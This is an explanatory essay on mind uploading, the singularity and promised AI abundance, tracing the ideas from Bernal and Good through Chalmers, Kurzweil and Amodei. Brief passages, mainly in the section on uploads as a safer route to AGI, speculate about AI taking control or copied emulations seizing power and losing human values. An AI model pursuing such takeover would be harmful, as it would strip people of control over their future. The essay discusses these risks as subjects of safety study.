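# Mind uploading, the singularity and the promise of AI-driven abundance

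## What mind uploading, the singularity and abundance mean, and where the ideas came from

Mind uploading is the proposal to move or copy a person's mind from the brain to a computer, where it would continue as a running program. The resulting mind is called an upload, and no one has yet uploaded a human mind. The singularity is a period of technological change too fast or too deep for earlier expectations to hold. Most writers who use the word expect it to come from machines that design better machines. Abundance is the promised state in which AI and robots make most goods and services so cheap that material want ends.

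Mind uploading, the singularity and abundance don't require one another. Researchers might learn to copy a brain over a century of slow progress, and robots might make goods cheap without becoming more intelligent than the people who built them. But several authors have defended the ideas together, usually on the grounds that if computers come to think faster and better than people, people who want to keep up may have to leave their biology behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) starts from that thought in *Mind Uploading* and then asks how people could do this.

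### Three ways to upload a mind

Destructive uploading, which the brain does not survive, may well become feasible first. In the version Chalmers describes, technicians freeze a brain and work through it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. Neuroscientists already use a similar method on small animals to make connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope.

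Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece. Chalmers imagines tiny robots that each attach to a single neuron, learn to reproduce its behaviour and connections, and take its place once the imitation is good enough. The robots then move on to other neurons until every neuron has been replaced. By then, the computation might be running on a machine outside the skull, linked by radio.

Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain intact. It would need a scanner that works from outside the head, as functional magnetic resonance imaging does today, but in enough detail to record what individual neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) are doing. Chalmers saw no sign that such technology was coming soon. If it worked, both the original person and the upload would exist afterwards, which is why philosophers return to this case when they ask who the upload is.

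### Emulation and simulation

Chalmers also mentions reconstructive uploading, which would rebuild a mind from records of the person. Whether records could ever be enough depends on the distinction between simulation and emulation, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 technical roadmap and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the process that produced them, while an emulation matches them because it runs the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

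Their illustration is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns statistical patterns in the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the writer never recorded, it will most likely make something up. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to work out the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

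Whole brain emulation is emulation of this kind applied to a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. They treat accuracy separately, since a model can have the right kind of inner workings and still get much wrong. The phrase "chosen level of detail" doesn't specify how much detail is needed. Some experts think a model of neurons and their connections would be enough, while others suspect it would have to include individual molecules. Chalmers (2010) uses "emulation" more loosely in *The Singularity*, to mean a simulation of internal processes close enough to replicate "approximate patterns" of behaviour.

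### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has caused a lot of confusion. To clear some of it up, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, separated three schools of thought in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

The accelerating-change school holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in one lifetime. Its bold version adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky places the inventor Ray Kurzweil in this school.

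The event-horizon school, whose chief advocate is the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, starts from the claim that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. Its members expect the future to become different in kind once something smarter takes over that role. In the strong version of this view, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is, just as predicting a chess computer's moves requires playing as well as the computer does.

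The third sense, an intelligence explosion, is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round speeds up the next. Yudkowsky, who counts himself in this school, compares the bold version to a nuclear chain reaction because the process runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* later divided the idea by what the loop has to include: software alone, software and chip design, or both of these and the building of chip factories.

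The core claims support one another, but the bold ones, as Yudkowsky points out, contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's hardware trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making predictions that the event-horizon school rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after minds much faster than ours take charge of it, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. Evidence for one sense is therefore not automatically evidence for another. A long record of steadily cheaper computing, for instance, supports the first sense far more directly than the third. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the core meaning, and most of the later philosophical argument is about it.

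### Abundance

Abundance is the least precise of the three terms. Its advocates apply it to energy and health as well as manufactured goods. They reason that machines able to do most human work would remove the cost of human labour from most products. Chalmers lists an end to poverty and a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and the end of the human race among its possible dangers.

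Some writers imagined abundance without an intelligence explosion. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, expected general-purpose robots to become cheaper than a small car and to cook, clean bathrooms and weed lawns well before any machine matched a human mind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, went further and wrote that if superhuman minds never arrived, and the singularity failed to happen, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He imagined that computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s and that people would see the result as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

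### From Bernal to Kurzweil

People hoped to escape the body's limits through science before computers existed. In his critical history *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas (2024) finds this hope in Condorcet, who asked in the 1790s whether the human lifespan had any fixed limit, and in the Victorian writer Winwood Reade, who in 1872 looked forward to "the invention of immortality".

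The British scientist J. D. Bernal published the first detailed scheme resembling uploading in 1929, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*. He proposed that people live in their bodies for sixty to a hundred and twenty years and then give them up. Surgeons would move the brain into a short rigid cylinder, bathe it in fluid, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and wire its nerves to mechanical limbs and to new senses for radio waves or X-rays. Brains linked electrically would later merge into compound minds that outlived their members. Bernal wrote before electronic computers existed, but he argued that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one would not break the continuity of consciousness, a claim that later proposals for gradual uploading also rely on. He called his account a fable, but gave the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of happening.

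The technological sense of "singularity" goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. Stanislaw Ulam, in the 1958 memorial article *John von Neumann*, recalled discussing ever-accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and Vinge noted that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind rather than superhuman intellect.

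That second element came from early computing. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The statistician I. J. Good had worked out the mechanism by 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers and many others leave out that condition when they quote the passage.

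Moravec brought the two lines together in *Mind Children* (1988), which presents intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. He did not want them to leave him behind. His *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes a robot surgeon that opens the skull of a conscious patient, models a clump of about a hundred neurons on a computer, and lets the patient press a button to switch between the clump and the model. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next. For "the squeamish" he offered a scan of the whole brain at once, or a portable computer that would study its owner for decades and take over at death. Because this computer learns from behaviour, perhaps with some help from brainwaves, it is closer to a simulation than to an emulation by the definitions above.

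Vinge introduced the term "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence in a 1983 opinion article, and his 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored spread the term. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. After the singularity, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a mass readership and based it on exponential trends in technology. He returned to the argument in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

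Several of these writers gave dates. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, and according to the online forum LessWrong, he dates the singularity itself to 2045. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, which counts against their timing and the hardware trends Yudkowsky relied on, but the feedback loop they described does not depend on any particular year.

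Academic philosophers mostly ignored these ideas until Chalmers's 2010 paper. Uziel Awret (2012) reports in his *Introduction* to the first of two special journal issues that the paper drew more than twenty commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, novelists and others.

### Transhumanism and its critics

Transhumanism, the movement that brought these ideas together, holds that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley was probably the first to use the word in its present spirit, in 1951, and the philosopher Max More says its modern sense comes from a 1990 essay. Thomas describes the movement as divided. Some transhumanists put their hopes in genetic engineering and longer biological lives, while others want to move into digital form. A libertarian wing stresses each person's right to alter their own body, and a progressive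 wing wants everyone to share in the benefits. Kurzweil rejects the label despite his influence on the movement.

Those who favour uploading generally rely on substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. The opposing view in the philosophy of mind is biological naturalism, the claim that consciousness depends on properties of living matter that a computer program lacks. Other critics start from embodiment, the way thought, feeling and selfhood depend on having and living through a body, or from ecological interdependence, the way each human life depends on other organisms and on the natural systems that sustain them all. They object that the uploading literature treats the body and the living world as inessential. Bernal, for example, called a civilised worker's limbs "mere parasites" on the brain, and Moravec wrote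 that everything about a person apart from the pattern in head and body is "mere jelly". Thomas makes a political complaint, that transhumanists discuss technology without considering what economy it would arrive in or who would control it.

Some of this disagreement is about what makes a life good, which no experiment will settle. Much of the rest is about narrower questions. Can anyone scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer? If so, would the upload be conscious, and would it be the same person or only a copy who remembers being that person? Is AI progress leading to an intelligence explosion? The promise of abundance also raises the questions of who would own what the machines produce and whether the planet can supply the energy and materials.

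## The case for uploading: why its advocates think it possible and want it

The argument that uploading is possible is short. The philosopher Russell Blackford, in *Would you upload yourself?*, needs only a sentence for it: if having a mind comes down to a brain carrying out the right computations, a powerful enough computer could carry them out too. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

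1. The mind is what the brain does.
2. A computer can compute what the brain does.
3. A detailed enough copy of the brain's parts and their interactions will do what the brain does.

If all three are true, a computer running such a copy of someone's brain would have a mind like theirs. The premises don't settle whether it would be the same person.

### The mind as computation

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who campaigns for uploading, told Vice that neuroscientists are 99.9 percent convinced that the brain is a mechanism. He argued that building a replica of a small piece of it is a mainstream idea, and asked why the same shouldn't be done for the whole brain. The percentage is rhetorical, but few neuroscientists would dispute the underlying point. Being a mechanism isn't enough to make the brain uploadable, though, since the heart is also a mechanism and a computer model of a heart pumps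 no blood. Uploading also requires minds to be substrate-independent. *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* compares such minds to software that programmers can compile to run on many kinds of machine. Koene's organisation, Carboncopies, claims only that if consciousness comes from the brain's computational structure, then it could in theory run on other hardware.

Chalmers argues that we should assume by default that silicon systems can be conscious, as systems of neurons can. Nobody knows how either could be conscious, he reasons, and we know of no difference in principle that favours neurons. He supports this with a thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time. *Futures with Digital Minds (2025)*, a survey of expert forecasts, lists a similar reason for thinking conscious computers possible, namely that it would be parochial to suppose only non-digital materials can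 support experience. However, the default assumption relies heavily on our ignorance, and a discovery about what neurons contribute to consciousness could overturn it.

*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis (2025)* distinguishes two views that people often confuse. Strong computationalism holds that the mind is a computational system. Weak computationalism holds only that a good scientific theory of the mind has to be computational, as a good theory of the weather does. Living on as a program would require the strong view to be true, but most of cognitive science supports the weak one. The success of computational models in cognitive science can therefore make the strong view look better supported than it is.

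The claim that a computer can compute what the brain does comes from the theory of computing. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could follow with pencil and paper. The thesis concerns procedures and has no bearing on neurons, though some people conclude directly from it that the mind is a computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy (2026)* points out that this argument needs a stronger, physical version of the thesis, and needs that version to be true of the brain. The physical version is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can compute. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, call it the basis for brain emulation.

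Nobody has shown that neurons do anything uncomputable. Chalmers accepts that if they did, no program could duplicate the brain's workings. Even if those workings are computable, duplicating them could take a calculation far too large for any machine that people could build.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

The central idea of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is that engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. They would need a database of all the relevant low-level information about the brain, and the local rules by which its state changes. For example, if the brain combines separate features into a single concept by making groups of neurons oscillate together, the engineers would not need to know this, because the oscillations would appear in the model as long as they had modelled the neurons and connections correctly.

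Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict definition of success. They describe the original system by a state x, which changes according to a rule f and some input I, and which produces an output O through a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if, in addition, each of its states can be paired with exactly one state of the original and F is the same rule as f under that pairing. Numbers in a computer's memory can therefore stand in for voltages in a cell, as long as they change in step with the voltages.

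Brains almost certainly fail this strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest error in the starting state grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that brains work well despite being noisy. They suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then behave in a way the original might have, which is arguably all anyone can ask, since no brain would do exactly the same thing twice.

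Engineers can copy a brain without understanding it only if they know how much detail to copy. This requires a level of detail, somewhere between single atoms and whole brain regions, below which the finer workings make no functional difference to the larger ones. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so a program can emulate an old machine by reproducing its stored bits and ignoring the electric currents that carried them. Turbulent fluids do not, because nobody can predict the large swirls exactly without modelling the small ones. It is not obvious whether the brain has scale separation, since stimulating one neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks it.

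In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants put the cut-off between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks neurotransmitters and the products of metabolism. The participants had come to discuss how to emulate a brain, so the poll is weak evidence that a cut-off exists.

The computer scientist David Dalrymple makes a more direct argument in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about his plan for uploading. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse no further than across the gap at a synapse, so everything else that matters must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. Thinking therefore depends on what happens in membranes and synapses, and a scan can ignore most of what is inside the cell. He adds that the scan would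 still have to record which proteins are in the membranes, and how densely.

One reader of the dialogue replied that the argument covers only what happens in seconds, while most of what we value in a mind takes minutes. Learning depends on slower chemical changes that alter the synapses themselves. Dalrymple has reportedly made a similar point, that an upload without these changes might be like the patient H.M., who could not form new memories.

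A further worry about destructive scanning is that it records a brain in which all activity has stopped. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay from the Brain Preservation Foundation, responds by citing operations in which surgeons cool the patient to about 10°C and stop the blood flow for an hour. At that temperature neurons no longer communicate, yet patients wake up as themselves. This suggests that the brain's lasting structure can hold a person's memories and character while neural activity has stopped. It doesn't show how much of that structure a scan would have to capture.

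### Which assumptions are philosophical

Sandberg and Bostrom list eight assumptions behind whole brain emulation. They label two as philosophical, five as computational and one as neuroscientific, but the computational and neuroscientific assumptions are all factual claims about brains and computers.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything, including the mind, depends on the physical | Philosophical |
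| Multiple realisability | Different physical systems can have the same mental state | Philosophical |
| Computability | A Turing machine can compute brain activity, or any uncomputable part has no relevant effect on behaviour | Empirical |
| Non-organicism | Knowing the parts and their interactions is enough | Empirical |
| Scale separation | Below some level, finer detail stops mattering | Empirical |
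| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them | Empirical |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could actually build can run the model | Empirical |
| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some of the body, but not all of it | Empirical |

Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism convenient but unnecessary, since some non-physicalist theories would also allow an emulation to have a mind. Multiple realisability matters only for some purposes. Their roadmap sets out levels of success, starting with a list of the brain's parts and rising through emulations that behave like a typical human, behave like a particular human, and could do a human job. None of these levels requires a strong philosophical assumption. The top levels, an emulation that has experiences of its own and one that continues the original person's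 life, do raise philosophical questions. Sandberg and Bostrom leave those levels aside, although they are the only ones that matter to someone who hopes to survive by uploading.

Attempts at emulation would test the empirical assumptions directly. If brain activity were uncomputable in some important way, the models should go visibly wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom think that enough apparent success would also be persuasive evidence for multiple realisability. That is less clear, since an accurate emulation of a person would insist that it was conscious because the person would, whether or not it experienced anything.

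The most careful philosophical defences claim less than enthusiasts do. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness (2026)* argues that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal and computational organisation, then any artificial system with that organisation has the features that matter for consciousness. In that case, it is not enough for critics to object that a simulation is not the real thing. But the paper leaves open whether consciousness does depend on such organisation, and whether ordinary digital computers could have the right kind.

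### What advocates hope to gain

The oldest motive is to avoid death. Koene traced his interest to a novel he read at thirteen, Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars*, in which a central computer stores a city's inhabitants and rebuilds them. Running out of time frustrated him more than anything else about his own life. An upload would not age, and it could take on artistic or scientific projects too long for a normal lifespan.

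An uploaded mind could also keep backups. "Right now, people think it's irresponsible not to back up our PCs," Kurzweil says in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, and he expects people to find it remarkable that nobody could back up a brain in 2010. In Moravec's description, if an accident destroys the machine you live in, someone loads your stored copy into a blank computer, and you carry on without the experiences you have had since making it. He admits that people with a recent backup would still panic when about to die, and calls this "an evolutionary hangover", though the panic would be justified if the restored copy were not the same person.

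Speed appeals to Moravec almost as much. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, and computer components were already switching billions of times a second when he wrote *After Life*. He imagines an upload turning up a dial to think a thousand times faster, so that it could research whether to catch a falling object while the object was still in the air. At that speed, a month would feel like most of a century. An unmodified person might go mad with boredom, so Moravec expects uploads to edit their programs early on to delay it.

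A program can also travel as a signal. Moravec imagines uploads crossing space by laser, including one that visits a neutron star by beaming itself into a robot built there from the star's matter. An upload could choose a body to suit its destination. Koene likes the thought of bodies designed for space, with no need for oxygen, or of life in a virtual world. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) argues that evolution shaped humans to pass on genes in Earth's environment, but what people care about is the experiences and ways of thinking that make up their minds. If so, we have more reason to preserve the pattern of a mind than a sequence of DNA, and should want minds that can adapt to many environments. Koene calls whole brain emulation the most conservative way to get there, because it starts by reproducing what the brain already does.

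Several advocates see keeping up with machines as the most pressing reason to upload. Moravec thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries "in baby-talk". He considered two ways to keep up without uploading and rejected both. Genetic engineers could improve the brain, but they would still have to build it from protein and slow neurons, and the result would be "a second-rate kind of robot". Surgeons might put a human brain into a robot body, but its intelligence would still be fixed. Chalmers's discussion of uploading also starts from the need to keep up with machines.

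This motive fits badly with the wish to survive. Moravec expects uploads to swap memories and skills with one another, because someone else's will usually be better. In the long run, he writes, you would remember mostly other people's experiences, and the idea of a separate "you" would become fuzzy. An upload that edited itself enough to keep up with the machines might retain little of the person who wanted to survive.

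### Uploads as a safer route to powerful AI

Some researchers want brain emulation for everyone's sake, because they worry that the builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most or all intellectual tasks, may fail to give it goals compatible with human life. An emulation of a decent person would start out with human values. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" and adds that their speed could allow more time for safety work. If a developer four years ahead of its nearest rival ran emulated researchers a thousand times faster than human ones, they could do four thousand years of safety work before the rival caught up. Dalrymple's plan relies on the same reasoning, that uploading would let people who work on AI safety think faster.

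Salamon presents emulation as an intermediate step with its own risks. Emulated researchers could also build AGI faster, competition or careless editing could strip them of their human values, and a group of copies of one person might seize power. She still thinks the odds are probably better with emulation than without it. She acknowledges that some of her safeguards would raise moral problems, since they involve repeatedly testing a person and restarting them from a saved copy.

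In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares emulation with designing AGI from scratch and with neuromorphic AGI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain. He follows Bostrom in ranking neuromorphic AGI as the most dangerous, because it would be as messy as a brain but lack human compassion. Bostrom seems to prefer AGI designed from scratch to emulation, because designed AGI will eventually be more powerful. Humanity therefore has to survive its arrival in any case, and building emulations first adds another dangerous transition.

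Eth replies that emulation would make the later transition safer. He argues that psychologists already know how to look for antisocial traits in people, and that none of the world's billions of human-level minds has taken it over. Brains are also messy, so an emulated one would be hard to improve quickly, leaving time to intervene. He expects the public to want the first uploads to be unusually ethical people, but concedes that in Robin Hanson's imagined economy of copied workers, employers would choose the most profitable workers.

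The main objection is that the research would probably produce neuromorphic, or brain-like, AI first. Salamon lists three requirements for emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. All three would also help people build such AI. A complete emulation needs nearly everything to work, whereas an AI company could profit from a partial discovery about how the brain learns. A project that stalled halfway might therefore hasten the neuromorphic AGI that Eth and Bostrom fear most.

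Eth responds by favouring tools that would help emulation more than its rivals, such as nanoscale probes that record activity inside synapses. He reasons that emulation needs this fine detail, while neuromorphic AGI needs general principles. But he accepts that such probes would advance neuroscience as a whole, so the benefit depends on how much they speed up each route. Thirty researchers met partly to assess such risks at the workshop described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), which records no consensus on whether the neuroscience would boost AI without making it safer.

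In the dialogue on Dalrymple's plan, one participant asks whether developers could take a shortcut by training a large AI model to predict brain activity instead of words. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, replies that the result might be powerful without being reliably human, because a system can match a brain's recorded behaviour and still act differently in new situations. The safety argument for uploading depends on copying the process that produces human values, so it weakens whenever engineers use training to fill gaps in the copy.

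Timing may be an even bigger problem. Foresight Institute says the plan is viable only if AGI does not arrive very soon. At the 2023 workshop, Thiergart said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Dalrymple hoped for human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Jacob Cannell, another speaker, argued that emulation would also have to cost no more than AGI to be economically viable.

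The physician Max Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he says he is now less certain that it would help, given how fast AI is developing. He values emulation more as a tool for studying the brain and testing treatments. Because scientists will have to pool data from many brains, Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, with no particular person's memories or personality. Such emulations could serve research well, but nobody would survive as one, and nobody could trust one on the basis of a known person's good character.

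## The case for a singularity and for the abundance it is said to bring

Uploading to keep up with machines makes sense only if machines are going to leave people behind. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers all argued that this could happen, for different reasons. The heads of the largest AI companies now take much of the argument for granted and write about what such machines could provide.

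### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good's intelligence explosion begins when an ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine than its human makers could. That step is hard to dispute because Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, including design. A sceptic has to deny that anyone could build the first such machine, or that the improvements would continue.

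Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already tried to show that the first machine was within reach. He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that creatures had human form for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. The time evolution took is at best a rough guide to what engineers will find difficult.

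Good connected the intelligence explosion with abundance from the beginning. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he expected that once machines design better machines, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to them, after which "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on whether the machines had the aim of serving people. By 1962 he was predicting that medicine would make giant strides every month. He also foresaw overpopulation once disease was gone, and unemployment caused by efficient robots. He thought the machines would have to suggest remedies, preferably as a single system controlled by the United Nations.

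### Vinge and the loss of foresight

Vinge based his argument on how fast minds can test ideas. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because they have to try things out in the world. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Vinge reasoned that superhuman minds would run such trials much faster still, and that the resulting change would be as great as the difference between people and animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come within a century.

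People would then be too slow to predict what would happen next. Vinge noticed this problem as a novelist, because science fiction writers who tried to work out the consequences of technology in detail kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". The point beyond which they could not predict was also getting closer to the present.

He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind equal to a human's but running much faster, from strong superhumanity, which would require a different quality of thought. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. By this standard, Moravec's upload, which turns up a dial to think a thousand times faster, would be only weakly superhuman until someone improved the mind itself.

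Vinge believed that nobody could stop the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. An agreement that rivals could verify would weaken this political claim.

If no one can foresee the world after the singularity, it is also hard to justify promising abundance. Vinge accepted this, and he thought the best outcome he could imagine looked a lot like the worst from another angle.

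### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks the future can be predicted fairly well. In a 2001 essay and again in *The Singularity Is Near*, he proposed a "law of accelerating returns". He argues that progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next, as when engineers design new chips on existing computers, and because success attracts money and talent. The rate at which progress speeds up can itself increase.

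Kurzweil accepts that any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but he claims that another then takes over. As computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the amount of calculation a dollar could buy kept growing exponentially. He concluded in 2001 that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at that year's rate.

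His best-known dates come from extending these curves. As Fortune (2026) summarises them, AI reaches human-level intelligence around 2029 and keeps accelerating until people and computers essentially merge around 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he imagines this merger happening through tiny devices that link the brain to computers elsewhere, so that people think partly with machines. He has said that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" in this way, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a University of Southern California publication, not the better-known essay of the same title. Good's machines leave human intelligence "far behind", but Kurzweil expects people to keep up by becoming part of the machine intelligence. Scientific American describes the hoped-for result as "cybernetic immortality".

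Kurzweil's forecasting record is mixed. He predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 percent, though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. A deeper problem is that the law is best supported for the price of computing, while his forecasts are about what computers will be able to do. Chalmers objected in 2010 that software was the bigger bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. AI has advanced so quickly since then that Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 now looks much less eccentric.

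### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted a version of the argument that did not depend on dates or hardware curves. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

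1. Unless some "defeater" prevents it, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.

If all three are true and nothing intervenes, superintelligence will arrive before too long.

The qualifications make this claim much more cautious than it sounds. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the research. Chalmers does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because that would reduce the conclusion to the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

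Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be an AI. This argument doesn't require anyone to survive the process, because the emulation serves only to show that machines can reach the human level. It also doesn't depend on whether the emulation is conscious. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life. The argument for a singularity therefore assumes less about minds than the argument that a person could survive as an upload.

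Chalmers bases the second premise on "extendible" methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since it gives parents no clear way to make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be either, since engineers who copied a brain without understanding it would not know how to make it more intelligent. They could run it faster, but Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence. Programming and machine learning look more promising, because their users keep finding ways to improve them.

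The third premise, which expresses Good's idea of an explosion, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After fifty generations, the machines would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if each gain were only half the size of the one before, 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, the machines would never get more than about 22 percent beyond the starting point. Whether there is an explosion depends on which pattern is closer to the truth, and Good's reasoning doesn't establish which one is.

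The numbers also rest on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between systems. Chalmers starts from that assumption for simplicity but grants that someone might reject it.

A separate argument concerns speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

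2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers acknowledges. He thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect machines to approach the physical limits, which are probably far above human speed. It also assumes that designers never have to wait for anything slower than themselves, such as the construction of a chip factory.

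### From machine intelligence to abundance

Chalmers's conclusion does not imply that anyone will be better off. The argument for abundance also requires claims about how much intelligence can speed up science, manufacturing and the spread of what they produce.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most careful account of the scientific part. It describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The computers used to train it can then run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Expert thought would become cheap because nobody would have to educate each expert separately.

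Amodei then asks how much a given task would benefit from greater intelligence. He rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days, because intelligence is not the only limit on progress. Cells grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to be run in sequence. Data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks these constraints will limit its effect on the rest of science.

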